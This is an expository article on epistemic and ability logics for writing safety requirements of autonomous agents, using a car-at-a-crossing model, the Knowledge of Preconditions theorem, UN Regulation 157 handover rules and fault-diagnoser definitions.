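# Epistemic and Ability Logics for Stating Safety Properties of Autonomous Agents

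## How logic represents what an agent knows and can do

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. It adds an operator, K, to ordinary logic. For any sentence φ, such as "there is a person ahead", K φ means "the agent knows that there is a person ahead", and the logic defines exactly when K φ is true. Logics of ability do the same for sentences of the form "the agent can make sure that φ". Philosophers developed the first epistemic logics to describe what people know and believe. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have applied them to processors in a network, and later to robots and vehicles. Engineers and accident investigators already say that a car didn't know anyone was there, or that it could have stopped in time. These logics define such statements precisely enough for someone to prove or refute them.

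People who share a road with an autonomous car will want at least three things from it besides good driving. It should recognise a hazard, such as a person standing in front of it. It should foresee where its current action leads early enough to choose another. After an accident or near miss, it should be able to explain why it drove on.

Engineers commonly use temporal logic to write safety requirements as formulas they can verify a system against. Temporal logic describes how facts change over time, and Amir Pnueli proposed using it in 1977 to reason about the correctness of programs. "Never hit anyone" is a temporal requirement, as is the typical example in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), that a vehicle must get from A to B while avoiding obstacles. Not hitting anyone is the most important thing a car can do, but these requirements concern the positions of cars and people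 over time, which none of the three demands does. Suppose two cars each pass to the right of a person standing in the left lane. One car had detected the person, while the other had a dead sensor and happened to be in the right lane. Both trips satisfy "Never hit anyone." If the engineers check the requirement against every trip the second car could make, they will find one that ends in a collision, but the requirement still doesn't express what was wrong on the lucky trip, which is that the car didn't know the person was there.

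In *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, Raimondi similarly complains that software engineers and certification authorities have concentrated on temporal specifications, while autonomous cars and airspace shared by human and automatic pilots produce requirements that go beyond them. One of Raimondi's examples, from a 2015 paper by Chen and colleagues, concerns a pilot who is unaware of a stall. The dangerous condition is that at some point the aircraft stalls while the pilot's certainty of a stall is below 5% (an arbitrary limit). Temporal logic can express "at some point the aircraft stalls", but the part about the pilot's information requires a second kind of operator.

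### Situations an agent cannot tell apart

The standard account of K starts from the situations an agent cannot rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who is listening to a yard she cannot see. If there is a hen in the yard, it clucks all the time, and if there is a dog, it never barks. There are four possible situations, since the yard may or may not contain a hen and may or may not contain a dog. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. The clucking rules out the two situations without a hen, but Zoe would hear the same thing with or without a dog. Both remaining situations include a hen, so she knows there is a hen. Only one includes a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

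The general rule has the same shape. A model consists of a set of possible situations, a record of which basic facts hold in each, and for every agent a relation ~ that links the situations the agent cannot tell apart. Logicians call this a Kripke model, after Saul Kripke. Writing s ⊨ φ for "φ is true in situation s", the rule for knowledge is

s ⊨ K φ if and only if t ⊨ φ for every situation t with s ~ t.

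With several agents K takes a subscript, and K_a φ means that agent a knows φ.

For Zoe, the relation ~ rests on a guess about human hearing, but an engineer can determine it for a machine from the design, using the machine's local state. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the rule of thumb that an agent's local state consists of the local information it may use when deciding which action to take. Two situations are indistinguishable to the agent exactly when its local state is the same in both. The handbook chapter *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three variables x, y and z, each 0 or 1. A processor that can read only x and y has the same local state in 010 as in 011, so in both situations it knows that y is 1 but does not know the value of z.

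Knowledge in this sense is something an outside observer ascribes to the machine, which needs no concept of knowing and need not compute anything. Moses applies this even to a bedside lamp, whose switch, when off, can be said to know that the lamp is not lit. When the switch is on, it knows that the lamp is shining unless the model includes a course of events in which the bulb has burnt out.

What an agent knows in a model depends on which possibilities the modeller has included. If an engineer forgets that a car's sensor can fail silently, the modelled car will know much more than the real one does. Proofs about the model will still be correct, but they may not hold for the real car.

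The modeller also has to decide how much of the past to include in the local state. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, compare several choices. If the local state holds the agent's complete history, the agent never forgets, an assumption called perfect recall. At four o'clock, such an agent still knows that it once knew it was three o'clock. If the local state holds only the current contents of memory, two different pasts can lead to the same state, and the agent then cannot tell which of them it had. At the other extreme from perfect recall, an agent whose local state never changes still knows every fact that holds throughout the model. For specifications of systems that must explain themselves, *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) adopts perfect recall and a shared clock, so an agent knows φ when φ holds after every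 history of the same length that would have given it the same observations.

### The laws of knowledge and of belief

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation. Every situation is linked to itself, links run both ways, and two situations linked to a third are linked to each other. The situations therefore fall into separate groups, within which the agent can make no distinctions. From this alone follow the laws that logicians file under the name S5:

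- Truth: K φ → φ. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- Closure under known consequence: if K φ and K(φ → ψ), then K ψ.
- Positive introspection: K φ → K K φ. An agent that knows φ knows that it does.
- Negative introspection: ¬K φ → K ¬K φ. An agent that does not know φ knows that it does not.

The first law holds because the actual situation always belongs to its own group. The second holds because if φ and φ → ψ are both true throughout a group, so is ψ. Halpern and Moses also include a rule that every agent in a system knows whatever is true everywhere in that system.

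The introspection laws are doubtful as descriptions of people, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledge. A pupil who can work out an answer after a few more questions may, in a sense, have known it all along without knowing that they knew it. Negative introspection is even more doubtful, because there are things people do not know they don't know, which Donald Rumsfeld called "unknown unknowns".

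By contrast, if a machine with a definite local state does not know φ, it knows that it does not. Its not knowing φ means that φ is false in at least one situation in its present group. The group is the same for every situation in it, so the machine fails to know φ in all of them, and hence knows that it does not know φ. This argument doesn't depend on psychology, and it shows only that the local state contains the information needed to detect the ignorance, not that any code uses it. Closure needs the same caution because it treats the agent as knowing every consequence of what it knows, however long the derivation. Logicians call this idealisation logical omniscience.

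With only one agent, nesting K operators adds little, because any formula with nested K's reduces to one without them. For example, K K φ is equivalent to K φ. Nesting becomes useful once there are two agents, because a statement like "the car knows that the pedestrian knows it is coming" does not reduce to anything simpler.

Belief needs a separate operator because beliefs can be false. B φ is true when φ holds in every situation the agent considers possible, which may not include the actual one. For example, a car with an outdated map may believe that the street it is turning into is free of traffic when it is busy. Logics of belief therefore drop the truth law and usually replace it with a consistency requirement, that the agent never believes a contradiction. They keep closure and both kinds of introspection, and the resulting system is called KD45. Logics with both operators often add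 K φ → B φ, so that knowing something implies believing it.

Papers do not always reserve K for knowledge and B for belief. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives a vehicle a set of "alternative realities" and writes K ψ when ψ holds in all of them. The paper describes this as the vehicle "believes to know", so the operator is B by the definitions above. Readers of a safety argument that contains K should check whether it means knowledge or belief, because only knowledge that the road is clear implies that the road is clear.

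### Time and ability

Connecting knowledge with behaviour requires placing situations in time. A run is one complete history of the system, and a situation is a run together with a moment in it. Two temporal operators are enough for most purposes. "Always φ", written □ φ, is true at a moment if φ holds at that moment and at every later moment of the run. "Eventually φ", written ◇ φ, is true if φ holds at that moment or at some later one. Each can be defined from the other, since □ φ is equivalent to ¬◇¬φ. "Never hit anyone" is written □ ¬hit.

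Combining these operators with K expresses properties that neither can express alone, and their order changes the meaning. K ◇ φ means that the agent knows now that φ will happen, while ◇ K φ means only that it will eventually know φ. If φ is a collision, for example, the second formula can be true even if the agent learns of the collision only on impact. *Knowledge in multi-robot systems* (2025) combines K with "eventually" in this way to describe what robots know about the space they move in.

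A well-studied example of the mixture comes from railways. In the model that Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, describe, trains on separate tracks share a tunnel with room for one, and a controller works the signals at both ends. One requirement is that, on every run,

□ (train 1 is in the tunnel → K₁ (train 2 is not in the tunnel)).

This holds in the model. Also, whenever train 1 is outside the tunnel, it does not know whether train 2 is inside. Train 1 never observes train 2, so its knowledge about train 2 comes entirely from the signals and from the fact that the trains obey them in every run of the model. A model in which trains can develop faults has more runs, so the requirement must be checked again for that model.

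Formulas built from □ and ◇ describe one run at a time, so linear temporal logic cannot express some ordinary requirements. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* gives the example "it is always possible for the robot to reach D". A branching-time logic can express this because it has operators for "on every path from here" and "on some path from here". The requirement becomes "from every state that can arise, some path leads to D". But that path may depend on somebody else opening a door, so the robot may not be able to reach D on its own. Ability logics therefore add an operator ⟨a⟩, where ⟨a⟩φ is true when agent a has an action or a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the others do, whether or not a knows which one it is.

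### Early history

Georg Henrik von Wright began the modern formal study of knowledge in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) interpreted knowledge in terms of possible situations, as almost all later work has done. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the idea in the 1970s. Planning programs of the time were designed as if they had complete knowledge of their problem. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, a revised MIT thesis, used a locked safe to show why an agent's lack of knowledge matters. A person who does not know the combination is physically able to dial it, but it would be misleading to say that the person can open the safe that way. Moore identified Hintikka's possible worlds with the situations before and after an action, so that one theory could cover both the knowledge an action needs and the knowledge it yields, as when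 someone dips litmus paper in a solution to find out whether it is acid. Researchers in distributed computing extended the formal study of knowledge to machines. Network protocol designers often argued informally that a sender knows a packet has arrived once it receives the acknowledgement, but their formal proofs avoided the word "know". Halpern and Moses, in a conference paper of 1984 that became the 1990 article, gave this reasoning a formal basis by defining a processor's knowledge in terms of what it has observed. Lomuscio and Penczek credit Parikh and Ramanujam, and also Rosenschein, with reaching similar models independently. The textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995), by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, made these models standard.

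### The crossing example

A small model illustrates these definitions. A car approaches a crossing on a road with two lanes. Either the road is empty (E), or one person stands in the left lane (L) or in the right lane (R). The car is far from the crossing or near it, and always knows which. It chooses once whether to brake, keep left or keep right, and at the next moment it has either hit the person or not. If it drives on in the person's lane, it hits them. Braking prevents a collision if the car is far away, but if it is near, the model stipulates that braking comes too late and the car hits the person whichever lane they are in.

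The weather is clear or foggy. In clear weather the sensor returns one reading for an empty road and another for a person, but the reading doesn't show which lane the person is in. In fog the sensor always returns the same reading, whatever is on the road.

| Road | Reading in clear weather | Reading in fog | Brake when far | Brake when near | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
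| E (empty) | nothing ahead | unusable | no hit | no hit | no hit | no hit |
| L (person in left lane) | something ahead | unusable | no hit | hit | hit | no hit |
| R (person in right lane) | something ahead | unusable | no hit | hit | no hit | hit |

When the car chooses, its local state consists of its distance and its sensor reading. Three road states, two distances and two kinds of weather make twelve situations. Since the unusable reading occurs only in fog, the car can always tell fog from clear weather, and the twelve situations fall into six groups. At each distance, one group contains only E in clear weather, one contains L and R in clear weather, and one contains E, L and R in fog.

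When the weather is clear and a person is in the left lane, the car cannot distinguish this situation from one with a person in the right lane. "There is a person ahead" is true in both situations, so K(person ahead) is true. "There is a person in the left lane" is false in one of them, so K(person in left lane) is false, even though the person is there. K(person in right lane) is also false. The car thus knows that the person is in the left or right lane without knowing which, so an agent can know an "or" statement without knowing either of its parts. These K statements have the same truth values when the person is in the right lane. When the weather is clear and the road is empty, the car knows that nobody is ahead.

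Suppose fog now covers the same scene. The group grows to include the empty road, where "there is a person ahead" is false, so K(person ahead) and K(person in left lane) are both false. The car does not know that the road is empty either, since L and R are still in the group. By negative introspection, the car knows that it does not know there is a person ahead, so K ¬K(person ahead) is true in every foggy situation, with or without a person. In fog, no program for this car can make its braking depend on whether someone is there, because the local state is the same in each case. But a program can make the car brake whenever it does not know that the road is empty.

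The example also shows that hitting people is different from failing to know about them. If a person is in the left lane and the car is far away in fog, the car may brake and hit nobody. "Never hit anyone" is then true of that run, even though the car never knew anyone was there. In clear weather, the car may know that a person is ahead, keep left, and hit them.

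## Why a safety rule about actions is also a rule about knowledge

A safety rule has to hold on every trip a car could make. If the rule permits an action only when some fact is true, the car must know that fact whenever it takes the action. Without that knowledge, the car might follow the rule on one trip but would break it on another possible trip. Moses named this requirement the Knowledge of Preconditions principle and proved it for models built from runs and local states.

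### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs two definitions. A fact φ is a necessary condition for an action α if φ is true whenever the agent does α in any run. An action is conscious if the agent's local state alone determines whether the agent does it. "Conscious" is Moses's word and doesn't imply awareness. If a machine runs a deterministic program and gets to act at every step, all its actions are conscious.

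It is a theorem that if φ is a necessary condition for agent a to perform a conscious action α, then K_a φ (a knows φ) is also a necessary condition for α.

Suppose the agent does α in a situation s without knowing φ. By the definition of K, there is a situation t with s ~ t in which φ is false. The agent's local state is the same in s and t, and α is conscious, so the agent also does α in t. This contradicts the assumption that φ is a necessary condition for α, since φ is false in t.

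Moses's main illustration is a cash machine. A bank wants its machines to pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but when she asks for cash, the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses the withdrawal. Paying her would have done no harm, but the machine's local state would be the same if her account were empty, so a machine that paid her now would also pay in that case. The bank's rule mentions only balances and payments, yet any machine that follows it must know the balance is sufficient before it pays.

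The crossing example works the same way. Suppose the rule is "keep to a lane only if it is empty", and the car is far from the crossing in clear weather, with a person in the left lane. The right lane is empty, so keeping right would hit nobody. But the car would get the same reading, "something ahead", if the person were in the right lane, and a program that keeps right in one case keeps right in the other. So the car is not allowed to keep right, because it does not know that the right lane is empty.

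| Sensor reading | Possible roads | Lanes known to be empty | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing ahead | E | both | brake, keep left, keep right |
| something ahead | L or R | neither | brake |
| unusable (fog) | E, L or R | neither | brake |

The rule puts no condition on braking, so the car may brake without knowing anything about the lanes. A far car that brakes hits nobody, whatever is on the road. In fog, however, the car must brake even when the road is empty. An engineer who wants to avoid unnecessary stops can see from the table which information is missing. A sensor that also showed the person's lane would distinguish L from R, and the far car could then pass on the free side.

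The theorem assumes the rule, which may be a poor one. When the agent is near the crossing and something is ahead, "keep to a lane only if it is empty" still allows only braking, and braking at that distance hits the person whichever lane they are in. Keeping right would at least miss a person in the left lane.

Real regulations contain both explicit and implicit knowledge conditions. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, explicitly allows a car to swerve across lane markings to avoid a collision only if its system has "sufficient information" about what is in front, beside and behind. The regulation also contains an implicit condition, in its limit on how hard a lane change may force an approaching vehicle to brake (3 m/s² for an ordinary lane change). The limit itself concerns only the vehicles' movements, but when the car detects no approaching vehicle, the calculation must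 assume one at the edge of the rear sensors' range, travelling at 160 km/h or at 30 km/h above the speed limit, whichever is lower. This is roughly the worst situation that the car cannot distinguish from an empty lane. A car that passes this test knows it will not force anyone to brake too hard, as long as nobody drives faster than the assumed speed.

The fact must also still be true when the car acts. A camera image from a tenth of a second ago may show an empty lane that someone has since stepped into. Programmers face the same problem when several threads share memory. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) points out that a thread receives no new information between its own steps, so a thread that relies on a condition must also have grounds to believe that other threads cannot make it false in the meantime.

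### Actions the local state does not settle

Suppose a car's planner issues the command "keep right" whenever there is something ahead, without checking the right lane. A roadside controller with its own camera blocks the command unless that lane is empty. The car now keeps right only when the lane is empty, but the planner doesn't know that it is. The theorem doesn't apply to the planner, because the planner's local state no longer determines whether the car keeps right. If the planner and the controller count as one agent, the theorem applies, and that agent knows the lane is empty when the car keeps right.

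A scheduler that decides when a program may run can have the same effect as the controller. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) therefore restates the principle for deterministic protocols, where an active process always does the same things in the same local state. Moses notes that variants of the theorem cover asynchronous systems and nondeterministic protocols.

Random choice also breaks the premise. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) gives a small example in which an agent does either α or something else, each with probability ½. "The agent is doing α" is trivially a necessary condition for doing α, but the agent's local state is the same whichever it does, so it does not know that it is doing α. This exception does little to relax a safety rule for a car. If a car that reads "something ahead" tosses a coin between braking and keeping right, it may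 keep right whether the person is in the left lane or the right. The state of the road doesn't depend on the coin, so the rule still requires knowledge.

Sensor faults cause more trouble than coin tosses. If the crossing example includes one run in which the sensor reads "nothing ahead" while a person is present, the car never knows that a lane is empty, so the rule permits only braking. An absolute rule therefore prohibits driving for a car whose only sensor can fail silently.

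Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem in systems where up to f agents may misbehave arbitrarily and may even record events that never happened. Requiring an agent to know that an event happened is then too strong. A weaker condition is K(the agent is correct → φ), which means that the agent knows φ is true unless it is itself faulty. Schlögl (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, treats this condition as a form of belief. *Communication Modalities* (2024) uses an operator called hope for what a message "φ" conveys when its sender may be faulty, namely that if the sender is correct, it believes φ.

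Redundancy can restore some knowledge. Kuznets and colleagues cite the old result that an agent needs at least f + 1 direct confirmations of an event, because f of them could be false. If a car has two sensors and at most one can be faulty, it knows the road is empty when both read "nothing ahead", because at least one of them is right. This knowledge again depends on an assumption about which runs exist, namely that both sensors are never faulty in the same run.

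### Rules that need to hold only most of the time

Most real safety targets are probabilities. A court that had to jail only the guilty would need to know that each person it jailed was guilty. Courts require only proof beyond reasonable doubt. Zamir and Moses interpret this standard as very strong belief, and ask what an agent has to believe if φ must be true with probability at least p when the agent does α. The agent's degree of belief in φ is the probability of φ given its local state.

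The agent's average degree of belief in φ when it does α equals the probability that φ is true when it does α. To meet a target of p, the agent must therefore believe φ to degree at least p on average. This result requires that, given the agent's local state, the truth of φ is independent of whether the agent does α, which holds if the action is deterministic or if φ concerns only the past and present. The condition holds for "the lane is empty", which concerns the present, but may fail for "the pedestrian will stay on the kerb" if the car chooses its action at random and the pedestrian reacts to it.

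A rule that requires a condition to hold with high probability on average can still allow an agent to act when it knows the condition is false. In one of Zamir and Moses's examples, Alice and Bob must fire together. When Alice has the signal to go, she sends Bob two messages, each of which is lost with probability 0.1, and he fires if at least one arrives. He replies "Yes" or "No" to tell her whether one did, and that reply is also lost with probability 0.1. Alice then fires whether she receives "Yes", "No" or nothing. Bob fires with her with probability 0.99, above the required 0.95. But with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, both messages are lost and his "No" arrives, so Alice fires knowing that Bob will not.

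A high target makes such cases rare. If the target is 1 − δε, the agent's average doubt when it acts, where doubt is one minus its degree of belief, is at most δε. If its doubt exceeded ε on more than a fraction δ of these occasions, those alone would push the average above δε. So its degree of belief must be at least 1 − ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the occasions when it acts. For a target of 0.99, δ and ε can both be 0.1, so the agent must be at least 90% sure at least 90% of the time when it acts. If a lane must be empty 9,999 times out of 10,000 when a car keeps to it, δ and ε can both be 0.01, so the car must be at least 99% sure on at least 99% of those occasions.

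The bound has to use a belief level slightly below the target, because the agent's belief may almost never reach the target. Zamir and Moses construct a system that meets a target p even though the agent's belief reaches p on only an arbitrarily small fraction of occasions. With a target of 99%, for example, the agent can be about 98.999% sure on 999 occasions out of 1,000 and certain on the other.

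For a car, the rare bad cases matter more. A car could meet the target of 9,999 in 10,000 even if it was certain the lane was empty on 9,999 occasions and on the other one drove into a lane where it was certain someone was standing. Few people would accept that car. Regulators can exclude it by requiring that each time the car keeps to a lane, its degree of belief that the lane is empty is at least p. Under the same independence assumption, this condition guarantees the overall target. It can also improve results. For example, if Alice holds fire whenever she receives a "No", the probability that Bob fires when she fires rises from 0.99 to 0.99899.

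### Acting together and acting in order

When agents have to coordinate, one agent's action can be a necessary condition for another's. Suppose that two agents must act simultaneously or not at all, and that φ is a necessary condition for the first agent's action. Since neither acts without the other, φ is a necessary condition for the second agent's action too. By the theorem, each must know φ when it acts. But "the first agent knows φ" is now also a necessary condition for the second agent's action, so the second must know that the first knows φ. The same reasoning repeats at every finite depth, so φ must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on. Moses proves that conscious actions which can only occur simultaneously require common knowledge of all their necessary conditions.

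Common knowledge can be impossible to achieve. If any message may get lost, an acknowledgement tells the sender that the message arrived, but the receiver doesn't know whether the acknowledgement did. If the sender acknowledges the acknowledgement, the sender is left with the same doubt. Zamir and Moses relax the requirement on Alice and Bob because no protocol over their unreliable channel can make the two fire together and also guarantee that neither ever fires alone. When agents can be arbitrarily faulty, designers may settle for a weaker requirement. In *Fire!*, Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021) study a joint action that either all correct agents must eventually take or none may take, and find that it requires an eventual form of common hope.

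Acting in order requires less knowledge than acting simultaneously. Suppose agent 2 may act only after agent 1 has acted, and φ is a necessary condition for agent 1's action. Moses proves that to act, agent 2 must know that agent 1 knows φ, written K₂K₁φ. If agent 3 may act only after agent 2, the condition for agent 3 is K₃K₂K₁φ, and so on. The proof assumes that all the actions are conscious, that each agent remembers having acted (a single bit of memory is enough), and that φ stays true once it is true.

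A car handing over to its driver is one such case. If the rule required the car to let go at the exact instant the driver takes over, the two would need common knowledge. Regulators can instead ask that the car release control only after the driver has taken over, and accept some overlap. The car must then know that the driver has taken over. If the procedure also has the driver take over only after the car has asked, the driver must know that the car has asked, and the car must know that the driver knows this before it lets go.

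A driver may knock a switch by accident. The premise that the driver's local state determines the action then fails, so the car cannot infer from the action that the driver knows anything. Regulation No. 157 requires protection against accidental input when the driver switches the system off by hand, for example by requiring a double press or an input that lasts a certain time. It also requires assurance that the driver is in control of the steering at that moment, for instance by confirming that they are holding the steering wheel.

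"The driver has taken over" remains true even if the driver lets go again and "the driver is in control" becomes false. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). On 1 October, according to the website GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council requested a change to two UN texts on such systems, GTR 26 and UN Regulation 185. Their proposal would require the system to keep safe control until the handover is complete, and to reduce its control gradually as the user takes over.

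If the driver does not respond to the car's request to take over, then under Regulation No. 157 the car starts a manoeuvre to bring itself to a standstill, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. If it simply released control after ten seconds, it would do so without knowing that anyone had taken over. The car can stop without knowing whether the driver has taken control, just as it can brake in fog without knowing whether the road ahead is clear.

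The K_driver in K_car K_driver needs to be interpreted with some caution. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) models the human operator as one more agent with a local state. While the warning light for low brake fluid is off, a driver cannot tell whether the fluid is leaking and knows only that the level is not yet critical. If the light may be broken, the driver doesn't know even that. People also fail to draw conclusions from what they can see, especially under time pressure, so Moses and Shamo argue that a model of an operator should limit how many inferences it attributes to the operator. Without such a limit, K_driver φ means only that the driver has the information, and the car may hand over control to someone who has heard the warning tone but not understood what it is for.

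### How the agent gets the knowledge

The theorem implies that the car must know the lane is empty, but not which sensor an engineer should buy or what code she should write. She may therefore object that an outside observer's description of the car doesn't help her build it. Moses calls this notion of knowledge "completely external" and argues that it leaves the designer two jobs: getting the necessary information to the agent and making the agent detect that it has it.

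There may be many ways to do the first job. In another of Moses's examples, four agents in a row each hold a number, and the agent at the left end must print the largest number and nothing else. In every correct solution, this agent knows the largest number when it prints. If each agent passes leftwards the larger of its own number and the one it received, the left-end agent needs only a single message from its neighbour to know the largest number. Seeing all four numbers is not enough if it cannot rule out a fifth agent. The agents might instead forward a number only when it is larger than any they have sent before. Then, if the left-end agent has a clock and knows how long messages take and how far away the others can be, it can learn from silence that no larger number is coming.

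Because the theorem holds for all of these designs, it can show that a task is impossible. Schlögl notes that no protocol will work if agents have to act before they can have the knowledge they need. Conversely, a protocol in which agents act as soon as they have all the knowledge they need can be optimal. Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses used the principle this way to design a protocol for agreeing on a value despite crashes, and proved that no other protocol strictly dominates it in speed.

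To write a program that detects knowledge, programmers can start with a knowledge-based program, whose conditions contain K, and then replace each K with a test on the local state. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes a robot on a track that starts at position 0 and must stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor may be off by one. The rule "stop when you know that you are at 2 or beyond" becomes "stop when the sensor reads 3 or more", because a reading of 3 means that the robot is at 2, 3 or 4, while a reading of 2 could mean position 1. The robot cannot overshoot, because at position 4 every possible reading is at least 3.

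With more agents this translation becomes hard. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) adds a second robot, which approaches from position 10 and may move only while it knows that moving cannot cause a collision. What it knows depends on where the first robot might stop, and therefore on the first robot's program. With perfect sensors they can stop at 2 and 3. With a sensor error of one, the first stops somewhere from 2 to 4 and the second somewhere from 5 to 7. In general the problem is circular, because agents' knowledge determines their actions, which in turn change their knowledge. Even deciding whether a knowledge-based program has any implementation is intractable. A weaker specification, which always has an implementation, requires an agent to have the knowledge when it acts but not to act whenever it has the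 knowledge. Some of these implementations are trivial, such as a car that brakes at every crossing even when the crossing is empty.

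## Recognising a hazard

A car that brakes at every crossing obeys the rule "keep to a lane only if it is empty" without distinguishing occupied crossings from empty ones. To recognise a hazard, a car has to respond when the hazard is present and not respond otherwise. Spacecraft designers have the same problem with faults. A satellite may have no sensor that detects a battery leak directly, so an onboard component has to infer the leak from other readings and raise an alarm, which starts a recovery procedure. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) uses a logic of time and knowledge to define what such an alarm should do. Its definitions apply equally well to detecting a person on the road.

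The component that raises the alarm is called a diagnoser. It is a deterministic program that receives only the observable events. Below, β is the condition the alarm signals, and A means that the alarm is on. β may concern the present or the past but not the future. For example, β can be "a person is ahead", but "the car will hit a person" needs the notion of foresight, which a later section introduces.

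The designer chooses how specific β is. In one of the paper's examples, a device has two sensors, each with its own generator and backup battery. Whether a generator fails or its battery leaks, the remedy is to run both sensors from the other battery. An alarm for "generator 1 is off or battery 1 is leaking" is therefore enough, and the diagnoser doesn't need to know which has happened.

### Two ways an alarm can fail

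An alarm is correct if it sounds only when β holds, and complete if it sounds whenever β holds. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an alarm that never sounds is correct and one that always sounds is complete.

Both properties involve a delay, because β may take time to show in the readings. After talking to industrial engineers, Bozzano and colleagues settled on three patterns. The alarm may have to sound exactly d steps after β, within d steps, or just eventually. Their formulas need some operators for counting steps and looking back:

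- X^d φ: φ will be true in d steps.
- ◇^≤d φ: φ is true now or will be within d steps.
- Y^d φ: φ was true d steps ago.
- O φ: φ is true now or was true at some earlier moment. O^≤d φ restricts this to the last d steps.

| Delay | Correctness (no false alarm) | Completeness (no missed condition) |
|---|---|---|
| exact | □(A → Y^d β) | □(β → X^d A) |
| bounded | □(A → O^≤d β) | □(β → ◇^≤d A) |
| finite | □(A → O β) | □(β → ◇ A) |

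If the diagnoser receives input only when something observable happens, the conditions on A apply at those moments.

The time left for a remedy determines the maximum delay d. If a backup battery can cover a power failure for ten steps, the alarm must sound within ten steps. The alarm for a person at the crossing must sound while the car is still far enough away to brake in time. Requiring only a finite delay is too weak for a car, since an alarm that first sounds on impact would meet that requirement.

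### When the readings are not enough

A condition is diagnosable if the available observations always establish its occurrence within the stated delay. For an exact delay the formula is

□(β → X^d K Y^d β),

which means that whenever β is true, the diagnoser will know d steps later that β was true d steps before. K here assumes perfect recall, so the diagnoser can use everything it has observed since the start.

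To refute diagnosability, an engineer looks for a critical pair, two runs in which the diagnoser has made the same observations but β was true d steps ago in only one of them. No alarm can be both correct and complete for a condition that has such a pair. Because the diagnoser is deterministic, its alarm is either on in both runs, which is a false alarm in the run without β, or off in both, which misses β in the other run. The argument is similar for bounded and finite delays, except that every moment at which the alarm could still sound in time needs its own indistinguishable run without β.

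Correctness makes β a necessary condition for sounding the alarm. The Knowledge of Preconditions principle then implies that the diagnoser knows β has occurred whenever a correct alarm sounds. Bozzano and colleagues prove this result as a separate theorem.

In the crossing example in clear weather, "there is a person ahead" is diagnosable without delay, because the sensor reads "something ahead" in L and R and "nothing ahead" in E. An alarm that repeats the reading is correct and complete. "There is a person in the left lane" is not diagnosable, because L and R form a critical pair. An alarm that sounds at "something ahead" is false when the person is in the right lane, and one that stays silent misses a person in the left lane. Better software and waiting cannot help, because the reading doesn't show the lane, even near the crossing.

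The designer can then either settle for "there is a person ahead", which is all the car needs to know to brake, or add a sensor that shows the lane. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) mentions methods that automatically search for a set of observations that makes a condition diagnosable, and for the cheapest such set.

### Conditions that are knowable only some of the time

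If the model includes fog, even "there is a person ahead" is no longer diagnosable, because L and E give the same unusable reading. Nothing changes in clear weather, but diagnosability must hold on all runs, and it fails on the foggy ones. Real systems often fail this requirement too. The paper gives the example of a burnt-out light bulb, which looks like any other until someone tries to switch it on.

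Giving up on an alarm altogether would be a mistake in such cases, so Bozzano and colleagues define trace diagnosability, where a trace is a single run. β is trace diagnosable at a given moment of a run if the observations in that run will establish it within the delay. The designer can then demand completeness only where it is achievable. For an exact delay, the requirement becomes

□((β ∧ X^d K Y^d β) → X^d A).

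The alarm must follow β whenever the diagnoser will by then know about it.

They also define maximality. A maximal diagnoser raises the alarm as soon as it knows the condition and keeps it on for as long as it knows. For the three kinds of delay, diagnosability and maximality look like this:

| Delay | Diagnosability | Maximality |
|---|---|---|
| exact | □(β → X^d K Y^d β) | □(K Y^d β → A) |
| bounded | □(β → ◇^≤d K O^≤d β) | □(K O^≤d β → A) |
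| finite | □(β → ◇ K O β) | □(K O β → A) |

With no delay, maximality is □(K β → A). Correctness gives the converse, □(A → K β), so a correct and maximal alarm is on exactly when the diagnoser knows β. Such an alarm is also complete wherever β is trace diagnosable.

Correctness and completeness need only temporal operators, but trace diagnosability and maximality need K. Suppose that a person is in the left lane in clear weather, the reading is "something ahead", and the left-lane alarm is silent. In the original model the silence is correct, because the person could have been in the right lane. If a barrier keeps people out of the right lane and the modeller therefore removes R, the same reading shows that the person is in the left lane, and the silence is a failure. The run is the same in both models, and only the other possible runs differ. A formula of linear temporal logic is evaluated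 on one run at a time, so it has the same truth value on this run in both models and cannot express the difference. A formula with K can, because its truth depends on every run that the diagnoser cannot distinguish from this one.

A maximal alarm for β, "there is a person ahead", is silent both when the road is visibly empty and in fog, so a program that treats silence as an all-clear will drive on in fog. Bozzano and colleagues' method for constructing diagnosers avoids this by adding a second alarm for ¬β, "nobody ahead". The diagnoser then knows that β is true, knows that it is false, or is uncertain. If the far car brakes unless the "nobody ahead" alarm is on, it stops for people in clear weather and always stops in fog.

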